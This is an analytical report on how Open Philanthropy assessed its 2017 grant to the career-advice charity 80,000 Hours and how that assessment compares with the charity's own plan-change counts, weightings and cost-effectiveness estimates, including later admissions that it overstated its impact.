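# Open Philanthropy's grant write-ups on 80,000 Hours, compared with the charity's own impact evaluations

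## The funder, the charity and how career changes are counted

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation in San Francisco that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has supported the charity since 2017. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Both organisations have published accounts of what the charity achieves, the funder on web pages about its grants and 80,000 Hours in annual reviews and evaluations. For years, the charity's accounts relied on a count of people who said it had changed their career plans.

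### Open Philanthropy and its grant pages

Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommends grants. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it is not a foundation and does not ultimately control the couple's money. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving. According to the announcement, the couple had given more than $4 billion through it, and other donors had added over $100 million in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A key reason for the new name was that it wanted to work with more of these other donors.

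The same announcement explains how staff choose grants. When a goal has a natural measure, such as the level of lead in people's blood, they can estimate results per dollar. For goals such as reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal estimates for single grants less informative and relies on qualitative comparison and ranking. The effect of career advice on people who may go on to work on such risks is similarly hard to measure, so it is unsurprising for a grant page to have no cost-effectiveness figure.

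A grant page is a public summary of a grant and the funder's reasons for making it. According to *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy aims to explain its thinking, including its hopes and reservations, without being exhaustive. Communications staff draft the text and the grant investigator (the staff member who examined the proposal) approves it, according to *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The investigator may also send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggests corrections.

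So the page is a different document from the one staff used to make the decision. Until about 2016, the funder used a single write-up both to make the decision and to explain it publicly. Then Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, announced that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, described a growing gap between the reasons staff had for their beliefs and the reasons they could reasonably share. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about risks from advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the funder ended its practice of writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025, and each of its funds now has a database of grants instead. A two-paragraph page is therefore very weak evidence of how thoroughly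 staff investigated a grant.

### 80,000 Hours

Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded the charity in July 2011 and called it High Impact Careers for about a year, according to its entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. They had given a lecture at Oxford that February on choosing a career for its social impact, and several people in the audience decided to change their plans completely. The present name refers to the number of hours in a typical working life (40 years of 50 weeks at 40 hours).

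80,000 Hours's main services today are a website with career guides, a podcast, one-on-one advising and a job board. Its current strategy adds documentary-style video and headhunting, and directs all of this work mainly at the risks of advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). In 2016, the year on which Open Philanthropy based its first grant, the charity offered an online guide for graduates in their twenties and four-hour workshops at universities. Until April 2025, it shared an umbrella organisation with two other EA groups, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities. Both groups appear often in 80,000 Hours's case studies.

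According to 80,000 Hours, by early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people one-on-one, and over 3,000 people had told it that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it and expected to do more good as a result. The second figure is probably an old count carried forward, because 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) already gave a total of 3,216.

### What counts as a plan change

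That number is a count of significant plan changes. Under the earliest definition, a person had to shift their credence in a career path, cause or next step by at least 20 percentage points, attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and have a plausible story of how it happened. Someone who moved from 55% medical school and 45% law school to 75% and 25% would just meet the 20-point threshold. The charity dropped this definition in 2015. A 20-point shift is hard to measure, and the rule technically admitted people who had only gone from 80% to 100% sure of their existing plan, although staff never counted them.

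80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* replaced it with a test that can be used in a survey. A significant plan change happens when someone tells 80,000 Hours that it caused them to change their intended career in a way they think raises their lifetime impact. The person has to name the old path and the new one, and say what kind of contact with the charity caused the change. Going from academia to politics counts, and so does staying in the same job while giving away an extra 10% of income. Feeling surer of a decision already made does not count, and neither does a new opinion about which problem matters most if the person's job and donations stay the same.

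The definition covers intentions, so a person can be counted before doing anything. The person reporting the change also judges both whether 80,000 Hours caused it and whether it is an improvement. The charity was open about this. It treated its total impact as the number of plan changes multiplied by their average value, and it assessed that value, including how much would have happened anyway, in a separate evaluation every year or two.

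Reports arrived by several routes. 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes* gives each route's share of the weighted total for 2016:

- Online tools on the website, which asked users whether 80,000 Hours had changed their plans, produced 30%.
- Feedback forms from workshops and coaching produced 29%.
- Emails from staff to a small fraction of users produced 13%.
- A yearly survey of newsletter subscribers produced 10%, and a standing survey on the website 7%.
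- Emails to Giving What We Can members who had heard of the pledge through 80,000 Hours produced 10%.

Each week staff checked the new reports against the criteria, often following up with the person. They logged a change when they learned of it, which could be long after it happened. The count therefore depends on how hard the charity looks for changes. 80,000 Hours (2016) acknowledged in that year's annual review that some of its growth came from surveying users more often and so catching a larger share of the changes. The count also misses some people whose plans changed, because they never fill in a form.

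### The weights

A raw count gives the same weight to a student who switches degree course and a lawyer who leaves to run a research team. In October 2015 staff therefore began to rate every change 0.1, 1 or 10, and the sum of the ratings became the charity's main measure, the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC). The scale is anchored at 1. Open Philanthropy (2017) noted on the page for its first grant that 80,000 Hours designed one IASPC to be worth about as much, in expectation, as one Giving What We Can pledge.

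Suppose 17 people report career changes in one month, and staff rate ten of the changes 0.1, five of them 1 and two of them 10. The ten small changes add up to 1 point, the five medium ones to 5 and the two large ones to 20. Two people therefore account for 20 of the month's 26 points.

The real figures for 2016 were less lopsided. The typical cases below come from 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016), and the counts come from the charity's December 2017 review.

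| Rating | Typical case | Changes in 2016 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A move to build skills, with less sign of a focus on the most pressing problems | 793 | 79.3 |
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, or choosing a medium-income job in order to donate | 653 | 653 |
| 10 | Joining an organisation such as GiveWell, or becoming a donor of over $100,000 a year | 19 | 190 |

More than half the people contributed under 9% of the points, while 19 people contributed about a fifth. In 2013 the concentration had been far greater: nine changes with the top rating made up 90 of that year's 102 points. (At the end of 2017 the charity added ratings of 100 and 1,000, which tilted the total towards a few people again.)

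A rating of 1 is meant to equal the value of one pledge, but most people with that rating did something else. In a random sample of 30 that staff drew from 2016, seven had taken the pledge, five were heading into policy work on the charity's priority problems, and the rest were pursuing start-ups, data science, doctorates and other paths. Staff had to judge whether a move into policy was worth one pledge, and they made hundreds of such judgements a year. Half of the 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 were moves into EA organisations.

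The weights are in some tension with the definition, which was supposed to keep the question of what would have happened anyway out of the routine count. A rating is meant to express how much *extra* impact a change will bring, so staff must answer that question week by week as they rate changes. A reader who sees a 10 can't tell whether staff thought the new career was enormously valuable and only partly their doing, or less valuable and almost entirely their doing.

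### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual is what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Someone who changed careers might never have done so, might have made the same change three years later, or might have made it at the same time because of a friend or another EA group. Nobody can observe this, so the charity has to ask people to imagine it.

Some people give careful estimates of what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Michael Page was a lawyer who gave most of his income to charity and already followed effective altruism closely when he read an 80,000 Hours article arguing that the movement lacked talent more than money. He left his job to work at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He told 80,000 Hours that without its influence, there was a 75% chance he would still have been earning to give (working in a well-paid job to donate) at that point, and a 50% chance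 he would be doing so in five years. By his estimates, 80,000 Hours' influence on his career shrinks over time, and in its own write-up it treats the benefit largely as getting him to move sooner.

More people were involved in Ben Garfinkel's career change. He was about to graduate from Yale without a firm plan, had already signed the Giving What We Can pledge and knew a few people in the movement. An 80,000 Hours staff member talked with him over dinner at an event, told him to read *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, and introduced him to a researcher at the Global Priorities Project, where he became an intern. He then took a research post on the politics of AI. 80,000 Hours conceded that someone else might have persuaded him later. Garfinkel thought it pretty unlikely that he would otherwise have had much contact with the movement that year. These views are compatible,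 and neither 80,000 Hours nor Garfinkel gave a percentage.

Self-reports can overstate or understate a charity's influence. People who like a charity may tell it what it wants to hear, while others may not notice, or not want to admit, that an article changed their mind. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, which covered the first 107 cases up to December 2013, observed that about a quarter of the people knew the staff personally and concluded that the charity had more likely overstated its influence than understated it. It also raised the idea of a randomised trial of the charity's coaching. Three years later, in *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, 80,000 Hours (2016) asked large donors how much of their giving they attributed to it, and now called the direction of the bias unclear.

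The trouble gets worse when several groups each count the same person. Joey (2018), a member of the charity Charity Science, pointed out in the post *Triple counting impact in EA* that when five parties are all necessary for something and each takes full credit, the movement as a whole claims 500% of it. One commenter replied that this is no contradiction, because each party's impact is a comparison with a different imagined world, and such comparisons need not add up. That seems logically correct, but it doesn't help a donor much, as another commenter's example shows. One group spends $6 on research, a second spends $6 promoting it, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Funding either group looks like a bargain if the other will do its part regardless, but a donor who funds both spends $12 to raise $10. Open Philanthropy, which funds several groups that build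 the EA community, is much closer to the donor who funds both.

Replying on 80,000 Hours' behalf under Joey's post, a commenter said that it usually claimed credit for no more than 30% of a plan change, mostly modelled as bringing the change forward by between six months and four years. Other critics thought the EA community would have produced the changes anyway. 80,000 Hours replied that it had helped build that community and so deserved part of the credit for the community's influence, and that only 9% of the people reporting changes were already heavily involved. The point about building the community is fair, but by the same reasoning, the friends and groups who sent people to 80,000 Hours deserve part of the credit for its influence.

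Of the 1,414 people whose changes the charity recorded between January and November 2016, 130 answered a question about how they had first heard of it. When the answers are weighted by impact, friends account for 30% and other EA organisations for 21%, with search engines and social media links at 6% each. Without the weights, the figures are 18% for friends and 22% for other EA organisations. The sample is too small to show that the most valuable changes come through friends. If those 130 people resembled the year's changes as a whole, their changes were worth about 84 points in total, and a single person with a rating of 10 would account for the entire gap between 18% and 30%. The question also covered only first contact, so the answers don't show whether a friend just mentioned the website or spent a year persuading someone to change career.

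Open Philanthropy's staff could read 80,000 Hours case files that the public can't see and knew many of the people involved. Their verdict is good evidence of whether an informed outsider found the charity's claims believable, though they worked partly from documents the charity had supplied. The charity's own count of plan changes is the best record of how many people reported a change, what they moved into and how that shifted from year to year, but it can't show how many would have moved anyway. Surveys by others, such as the 2024 EA Survey that the *80,000 Hours review 2023 to mid 2025* cites as a sign of the charity's influence, can include people the charity didn't select and compare its influence on them with other influences. They still depend on memory, and a survey of the EA community will mostly miss people who took the advice but never joined the community or have since left it.

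## Open Philanthropy's 2017 assessment

Open Philanthropy published its assessment in May 2017, on the page for its first grant to 80,000 Hours, which was $1,125,000 of general support that the charity could spend on any of its work. The forecasts on the page date from 16 December 2016, so the assessment was made before it was published. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who ran Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruism community, led the investigation.

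### What the money was for

80,000 Hours had told Open Philanthropy that it expected to use the grant to hire four junior staff, or fewer senior ones. The four would be a researcher, a careers coach, a software engineer, and someone for research, coaching or marketing. It also expected to raise salaries by about 30%, to match similar organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had just moved. The rest of the plan was marketing, including free books, Facebook adverts for university workshops, and online adverts aimed at past visitors to its website.

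The marketing budget was $125,000 for the first year and about $375,000 for the second, together 44% of the grant. Open Philanthropy would release the second-year money only if the first year went well. A substantial part of the grant would stay in reserve for the second year.

Some of this didn't match the charity's own plans. In its December 2016 review, 80,000 Hours said it would probably not hire for the next six months, because Ben Todd, its chief executive, couldn't easily manage more people. In February 2017, before the page appeared, it decided to stop giving workshops, so it no longer needed the workshop adverts.

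Open Philanthropy also announced that its next grant, in early 2018, would be the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, or whatever would bring the charity's bank balance to $3.75 million. If other donors' gifts were the smallest amount, Open Philanthropy would match each extra dollar they gave, so the charity had a reason to keep looking for other supporters. Open Philanthropy expected to give at least $750,000, but it reported that the renewal came to $510,000, limited by what other donors had given.

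### How Beckstead reached his judgement

Beckstead and his colleagues had followed 80,000 Hours for several years and knew the EA community well. They spot-checked documents from 80,000 Hours on individual plan changes and talked with its chief executive about how the charity has an impact. The page does not give the number of cases they checked or mention any interviews with the people whose plans had changed.

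Beckstead reviewed the page but did not write it, and 80,000 Hours staff reviewed it before publication. Some sharp criticism survived that review.

Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which 80,000 Hours was then legally part of. Open Philanthropy did not disclose this on the page, or on its page for the grant to the Centre (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The Centre's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) did disclose that the investigator of its $2.5 million grant was also one of its trustees. Two months later, in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2017) introduced him as "my boss, in a sense". According to *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards*, he was a founding board member and stepped down only in August 2023.

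Open Philanthropy had chosen Beckstead for this work knowing how close he was to the field. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* cited Beckstead's strong connections in the EA community and noted that Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to approve recommendations. In a December 2019 post for individual donors, Open Philanthropy said it was "no longer publishing all potentially relevant relationships". It didn't say when that policy began, so the 2017 omission could have followed that policy or been an oversight.

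A trustee knows a charity better than most outsiders do, but also has a stake in its success. The criticisms on the page are pointed enough that the grant doesn't look like a simple favour, but readers who want an independent opinion should probably trust Beckstead's confidence a little less. After a talk that year on funding the EA community, someone asked him how suspicious it was that people close to EA organisations rated them so highly. Beckstead (2017), in *EA Community Building*, replied that it was not incredibly suspicious, but that outsiders shouldn't take the conclusion on trust and could spot-check the parts of the argument most likely to fail. That's hard to do with 80,000 Hours, which lacked permission to publish many of its best cases and offered detailed case studies to people considering gifts of over $100,000.

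### The track record and its cost

Open Philanthropy based its case for the grant on past results. By the end of November 2016, 80,000 Hours had reported about 1,500 IASPCs, some 900 of them in 2016, and had spent an average of £472 on each. 80,000 Hours calculated this average by dividing its total spending of £709,582 by 1,504.8 IASPCs. Open Philanthropy was fairly cautious in using it, because the average for 2016 alone was £250.

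Open Philanthropy did not credit the charity with all of these changes. It thought a significant portion came from workshops and coaching, and another from people who found the website through searches, the media or links outside effective altruism. It thought a further significant portion came from people who would have made similar changes at about the same time anyway, because of other parts of the EA community. The page has no percentages, and Open Philanthropy was unsure of the main cause of many changes.

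Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of the IASPCs were meaningful and valuable. On his view, each of those cost at most £944, not counting what staff could have done with their time. 80,000 Hours put its 2016 spending at £250,000, and its full cost at perhaps £350,000 to £500,000 once it included what staff could have donated from better-paid jobs. If the same ratio held over the charity's whole history, that maximum would rise to between £1,300 and £1,900.

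Among the changes he accepted, he agreed with most of the 1s but would have rated the 10s somewhat higher and the 0.1s somewhat lower. Raising the 10s would change the total much more, because by the end of 2016 the charity had recorded about 50 changes rated 10, worth 500 points, and 890 rated 0.1, worth 89. Unless most of the 10s were in the half he doubted, his corrections to the weights favour 80,000 Hours.

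### The reservations

Open Philanthropy found some of the charity's documents "salesy" and thought they gave 80,000 Hours credit for more impact than was reasonable. The page quotes no examples, but the December 2016 review, one of its listed sources, has passages that fit. Among past plan changers' successes, 80,000 Hours reported that £2.5 billion of UK aid spending had moved in the direction the Global Priorities Project recommended, but conceded in brackets that it didn't know how far the project had been necessary for this. A year later, 80,000 Hours listed paying too little attention to credibility as a possible mistake, and resolved to stop using memes and to check its headlines for pitfalls.

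The documents also failed to separate the ways 80,000 Hours influences people, which matters to a funder because its money pays for particular activities. Frances Ding, a Harvard student who had mostly planned to go to medical school, first met effective altruism through a student group. Articles by 80,000 Hours, and then a workshop and coaching at a conference, turned her towards research on AI safety, and her professors and the local group reassured her that it was a practical career. It's hard to say which of these a donor should pay for to produce similar changes in other people. 80,000 Hours asked people what had mattered most in triggering their change, but identifying one main cause per person doesn't show how several worked together.

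To Open Philanthropy, many of the biggest successes seemed to have come from networking, which it thought unlikely to scale. Nick Robinson, a Cambridge philosophy student, taught himself data science after reading one of the charity's career reviews. He got his first job in the field because a staff member put him in touch with a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee who worked at the company. The dinner conversation that redirected Ben Garfinkel is a similar case, and spending more on advertising wouldn't produce more conversations like it. 80,000 Hours largely agreed in its 2017 review. It wrote that research and networking had produced some of its most valuable plan changes, but that it might not be able to repeat them, or that extra donations might not help.

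Open Philanthropy's remaining complaint was that 80,000 Hours had understated the role of other EA groups, which had helped bring about the changes or would probably have done so somewhat later. Of the five people profiled in the 2016 review, Robinson had been an intern at Giving What We Can, Ding had come through the Harvard group and Garfinkel had already taken the pledge. The review does name these groups and discusses what each person might have done otherwise. Its summary is less careful, and says without qualification that the charity "caused" 115 people to take the Giving What We Can pledge in 2016. Open Philanthropy's own pages also have some overlap in credit. Pledges count towards the 1,500 IASPCs on the 80,000 Hours page, and three months later Open Philanthropy listed all of Giving What We Can's pledges among the achievements of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

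### Why it gave anyway

Open Philanthropy still thought the charity's work was likely to be valuable and cost-effective overall. Beckstead was unsure whether future plan changes would cost more or less than past ones, but he expected a favourable return.

The page for the parent charity's grant helps explain how he could have so many doubts and still say yes. Open Philanthropy estimated there that Giving What We Can's pledges would eventually produce at least $150 million in donations that would not otherwise have happened, and called this a relatively low-end figure. Its growth forecasts imply that Giving What We Can had about 2,500 members at the time, so each pledge would be worth about $60,000. One IASPC is supposed to be worth about as much as one pledge, and at £944, or roughly $1,200, it would cost about a fiftieth of that $60,000.

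Even with a much harsher discount, the estimated benefit exceeds the cost. If none of the changes rated 10 is repeatable, only half of the remaining points are real, and staff time doubles the cost, each IASPC costs about £3,000 ($3,700), a sixteenth of $60,000. So the decision depends more on what a pledge is worth, and on whether a typical plan change is worth as much as a pledge, than on whether Beckstead's "half" should have been a third. 80,000 Hours later thought $60,000 might be a little high for new members and tried $20,000 instead.

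In his 2017 talk, Beckstead said his top goal for these grants was to find and recruit talented people for effective altruism's priority causes, especially AI and other global catastrophic risks. Raising more money for those causes ranked lower. When he assessed the parent charity, he also assumed that if thoughtful, well-meaning people change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments, the change is probably for the better. Readers who accept this assumption need less proof about each career, but those who doubt effective altruism's choice of causes probably won't accept it, and for them the page has little independent evidence that the new careers were better than the old ones.

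### The forecasts and how they turned out

The grant page lists five forecasts, which Open Philanthropy called rougher than usual. The outcomes of the first three below come from 80,000 Hours' December 2017 review, whose reporting year ends in November. The fundraising result is on the grant page.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 IASPCs in 2017 | 66% | Missed on the original scale (1,205); passed on the revised scale (about 2,400) |
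| It claims at least 2,400 IASPCs in 2017 | 33% | Missed on the original scale; borderline on the revised scale |
| It hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | Passed by one account (three hires), missed by another (one) |
| It raises at least $750,000 from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 70% | Passed (about $1 million) |
| It raises at least $1.25 million from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 35% | Missed |

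The original scale is the fairer test of Open Philanthropy's plan-change forecasts, because ratings were capped at 10 when it made them. On that scale, 80,000 Hours fell about 300 short of a total that Open Philanthropy had given it a two-in-three chance of reaching. The forecasts look optimistic even compared with the charity's own target. 80,000 Hours was aiming for 2,000 IASPCs in 2017 and said it wouldn't be surprised to miss, but Open Philanthropy gave it a one-in-three chance of reaching 2,400.

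On the revised scale, which added ratings of 100 and 1,000 at the end of the year, the counts that 80,000 Hours published give a total between about 2,375 and 2,505, depending on how one treats changes that already had a lower rating in an earlier year. The total could therefore fall on either side of the higher threshold of 2,400. Without one person's change, which was rated 1,000, the total would be between about 1,475 and 1,505 and might not reach even the lower threshold.

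Part of the shortfall on the original scale was deliberate, because halfway through the year 80,000 Hours dropped its overall target to concentrate on changes rated 10. It aimed for 40 of these and recorded 50, up from 19 in 2016. Beckstead had said he would rate the 10s more highly than the charity did, so he may well have preferred this result to a higher total.

These forecasts were also about what 80,000 Hours would *claim*, so a correct forecast would not have shown that the claims were true. In autumn 2017, Beckstead told Wiblin that he mostly didn't know yet how his grants had gone, and that he expected to be able to say more in a couple of years.

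### What happened to the hiring and marketing plans

80,000 Hours' 2017 review gives two counts of full-time hires. The summary lists three: Brenton Mayer as co-head of coaching, Peter Hartree as technical lead and Niel Bowerman to work on AI policy. According to the financial report, the charity hired only one, towards the end of the year, plus freelancers equal to about one more. The counts may differ because Mayer had accepted his offer before 2017 began and Hartree was already working for the charity part-time, which would leave Bowerman as the one new hire. Either way, the charity hired fewer people than the four it had planned, and it lost its head of growth, Jesse Avshalomov.

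The pay rise had a clearer effect. 80,000 Hours had serious talks with five people about joining full-time in 2017. Four worried about the salary at first, but learning of the increase reassured them.

One of Open Philanthropy's follow-up questions was whether the charity could give plausible evidence that marketing money had increased newsletter subscriptions, workshop attendance or, ideally, plan changes. There was little spending to judge. 80,000 Hours never ran the book giveaway, and from January to November 2017 it spent $19,572 on marketing, compared with $183,775 in its expansion budget and $125,000 on the grant page.

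80,000 Hours' main test was $11,000 of Facebook adverts aimed at students and recent graduates of top universities. After six months these had brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers, at roughly $3 each, and 13 applications for coaching. Three people had reported plan changes rated 1, and staff had marked eight more as possible 10s. The adverts clearly raised subscriptions, but the evidence on careers was thin, partly because big changes tend to take about two years. 80,000 Hours guessed that between 0.1% and 2% of the new subscribers would eventually produce an IASPC. Including its other costs, that meant $400 to $6,000 per IASPC, compared with just under $500 for its work as a whole. It decided not to expand the campaign, and its budgets for 2018 included between $27,000 and $52,000 for marketing, far below the $375,000 that Open Philanthropy had been prepared to release.

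Much of the money raised that year therefore stayed in the bank. 80,000 Hours expected to end 2017 with about $1.35 million, enough for about 15 months, up from about $320,000 a year earlier.

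## 80,000 Hours' own estimates of its impact

The 2017 grant page's sources included *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, a December 2016 evaluation in which 80,000 Hours concluded that it had probably justified its costs many times over. It was 90% confident that donations to it had so far done more good than donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. A year later it tried a more ambitious method and got a larger estimate. By the end of 2019 it had decided that it had been claiming too much.

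### The 2016 estimate

80,000 Hours had spent about £700,000, and it also counted as a cost roughly 28 years of work by staff, interns and volunteers. Staff thought they would each have donated about £18,000 a year in other jobs, which makes £504,000 in lost donations over those 28 years. The charity treated that figure as a minimum and rounded its total costs up to £1.5 million, or £1,000 for each of its 1,500 IASPCs.

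80,000 Hours estimated the benefit by asking 20 of the largest donors who had reported a plan change what they had given since, what they expected to give over the next three years, and how much of this they credited to the charity. Fifteen replied. The multiplier is the credited money divided by £1.5 million.

| Gifts counted | Total | Credited to 80,000 Hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already given, 2010–2016 | £2.3 million | £0.7 million | 0.5 |
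| The same, plus gifts projected for 2017–2019 | £15.0 million | £6.7 million | 4.5 |
| Lifetime pledges | £51 million | £19 million | 12.7 |

80,000 Hours had spent about £2 for every extra pound donated so far. The rest of its estimated impact depends on future donations. Together, the donors had given about £330,000 a year from 2010 to 2016, and they expected to give £4.2 million a year from 2017 to 2019, nearly 13 times as much. 80,000 Hours explained that the donors were young and their incomes were growing quickly.

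In an earlier evaluation of its first 107 plan changes, 80,000 Hours reported that 39 people were earning to give and expected to donate over £2.5 million in the next three years. The 2016 donors had actually given £2.3 million, which is close to that projection. But the two groups differ (the later one leaves out small donors and may include people who changed careers after 2013), so the match could be a coincidence.

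The multiplier also depends on how much credit donors said 80,000 Hours deserved for their giving. They credited it with 29% of their past gifts but 48% of their projected ones, presumably because those who felt they owed it most also expected their giving to grow fastest. Applying the 29% share to projected gifts as well would lower the multiplier from 4.5 to 2.9. 80,000 Hours also guessed that subtracting the useful work these people could have done instead of earning to give might remove up to half the value, but it didn't make that deduction. A full 50% deduction would lower 2.9 to about 1.5.

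It is easier to believe that the charity had covered its costs than that it had covered them 4.5 or 12.7 times over. Using the donors' own percentages, it would break even if only about a seventh of the projected money arrived.

80,000 Hours made a separate estimate from Giving What We Can pledges, which made up 13% of its IASPCs in 2016. Valuing each pledge at £58,000, as Giving What We Can did, gives £7,540 for an average IASPC, which cost £1,000. Adding the two estimates together would double-count between half and three-quarters of the large donors' money.

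### The 2017 estimate

Most people who change their plans don't do so to donate more, so in its 2017 review 80,000 Hours tried to value every kind of plan change in one unit, the donor dollar. Staff estimate how much money would do as much good as the change if it went to the places 80,000 Hours' donors would otherwise have supported. The estimate is supposed to allow for the chance that the person would have switched anyway, the good they would have done in their old career, the risk that they drop out, and the delay before any benefit arrives.

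80,000 Hours staff listed the ten most valuable changes in the charity's history and estimated the value of each. They relied heavily on a survey that asked about 30 leaders in the EA community how much their organisations would pay to have their recent hires. In most cases they also asked at least two people outside the charity for their own estimates, and combined the answers. They then added rougher averages for everyone else. The average for changes rated 1 came from a random sample of ten.

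| Group | People | Average value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-valued person | 1 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Rest of the top ten | 9 | $1.7 million | $15.2 million |
| Other changes rated 10 | 90 | $100,000 | $9 million |
| Changes rated 1 | 1,500 | $7,000 | $10.5 million |
| Changes rated 0.1 | 1,600 | $700 | $1.1 million |

80,000 Hours estimated a total value of $55.8 million, which was 29.3 times the $1.9 million it had spent over its history. Once it added $3.9 million for staff time, the ratio fell to 9.6.

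Most of that $3.9 million comes from 2017, when 80,000 Hours valued a year of one person's time at $528,000, up from $86,000 in 2016 and $25,000 in 2015 and earlier. The 2017 figure came from the same survey, in which organisations said they would pay $1.2 million for an extra year of a senior hire and $400,000 for a junior one. 80,000 Hours assumed that a third of its staff could have had senior jobs elsewhere and another third junior ones.

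The ratio of 9.6 is the more informative of the two because it includes staff time, which is a real cost. It is also slightly more reliable, because if EA leaders exaggerate the value of good staff, the exaggeration raises both the value of the plan changes and the cost of producing them, and partly cancels out. 80,000 Hours says on its *Our mistakes* page that it should have been more sceptical of these survey figures, partly because new recruits take up a lot of senior staff's time.

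Without the person valued at $20 million, the total is $35.8 million, which is 18.8 times financial costs and 6.2 times total costs. That would still be a very good return. The $20 million valuation is extremely uncertain. 80,000 Hours estimated a 10% chance that the true value was below $700,000 and a 10% chance that it was above $60 million.

Much of the value was also still to come, as it had been in 2016. 80,000 Hours counted value as "realised" once a person had contributed work or money to one of its top problems. By that standard, the $20 million person had realised $7.5 million, and the other nine had realised $2.7 million between them, less than half of the charity's total costs.

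80,000 Hours also claimed that its cost-effectiveness ratio had almost doubled during 2017, from 5.2 to 9.3, but it calculated the earlier figure incorrectly. It divided the value of all plan changes up to the end of 2016 by $4.1 million, its cost for 2017 alone. Its own cost table gives $1.7 million up to the end of 2016, so the ratio actually fell from 12.5 to 9.3. The fall is entirely due to the new price of staff time. On financial costs alone, the ratio rose from about 19 to 28, though without the $20 million person the later figure would have been about 18.

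### Why it added ratings of 100 and 1,000

Under the old scale, everyone in the top ten had the same rating as someone whose change was worth $100,000. 80,000 Hours concluded that changes with its top rating varied in value by a factor of at least 100, and that capping the scale might have led it to neglect the most valuable ones. With the new ratings, it could set targets for those changes.

The charity had moved closer to Beckstead's view of both the 10s and the 0.1s. Even without the top ten, it now valued an average 10 at about 14 times an average 1. In 2018 it stopped tracking the 0.1s because they contributed so little to the total.

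But Beckstead had suggested only modest adjustments, far short of a rating of 1,000. The new ratings also gave more weight to the big successes, many of which Open Philanthropy had attributed to networking. Higher scores for those cases don't much help a funder estimate what the next grant will achieve.

### How the reservations held up

80,000 Hours' 2017 review separately estimates what extra money would achieve through the charity's coaching process, leaving out one valuable change from that year that had come through networking. In September 2017 the charity spent $65,000 and expected eight changes rated 10 to follow within 18 months. That is $8,100 each, or $42,000 including staff time. It valued such changes at $110,000 on average, so the ratio of value to cost was 2.6, compared with 9.6 for its whole history. It thought 2.6 was probably too low, because changes tend to look more valuable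 as more information comes in. However, the eight changes were also a forecast. The gap between the two ratios is what one would expect if Open Philanthropy (2017) was right that many of the best past results would be hard to scale.

The next year's evidence supports the same conclusion. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) reported ten new changes rated 100 and judged that about half owed a lot to its articles and advising. It contrasted these with changes that came from personal contact with its founders, which might not increase as quickly with extra funding.

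Open Philanthropy had also complained that the charity didn't separate its different kinds of influence. In an appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) published a breakdown for 13 people whose changes were rated 100. Five said one-on-one advising had mattered most, four named a conversation with someone in the community, two named online research, one named an informal talk with a staff member, and one named an event. Among people whose changes were rated 10 that year, more than half named online research. The sample of 13 is small, but it fits the view that the biggest changes depend more on personal contact.

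Early on, 80,000 Hours partly accepted the criticism that other groups would have produced many of the changes a little later. Its 2017 review includes a rough calculation that compares years of staff work with years of other people's careers. If the 100 people rated 10 each spend 30 years in a better career, the charity has influenced 158 years for every year its staff worked. If it only brought each change forward by two years, the figure is 11. The donor-dollar values were already supposed to allow for this, so the 9.6 doesn't shrink in proportion, but the guess about timing clearly matters a great deal.

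By 2018, 80,000 Hours was saying that its deduction for what would have happened anyway could range from below 20% to above 80%, depending on the case. It didn't always accept estimates that favoured it. For example, one law student who had moved into AI policy put the chance of being on that path without the charity at under 5%, which 80,000 Hours thought was probably too low.

80,000 Hours also admitted that it had no good way to share credit with other groups. In its example, Sally gets 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another, and wouldn't have changed career without both. Both groups then get equal credit, which is far more than a funder would want to give the group that spent one hour. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours kept the counterfactual method because it had found major drawbacks in each alternative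 it looked at.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, tested these estimates most directly when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them more detailed questions about what would have happened without the charity. Some said it had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

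80,000 Hours then re-examined its records and found that five changes rated 100 or more failed its new standard. It called this the most important mistake it discovered in 2019, and said it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to cause a career change, especially for people who already had ties to the EA community. Open Philanthropy had written something very similar two years earlier.

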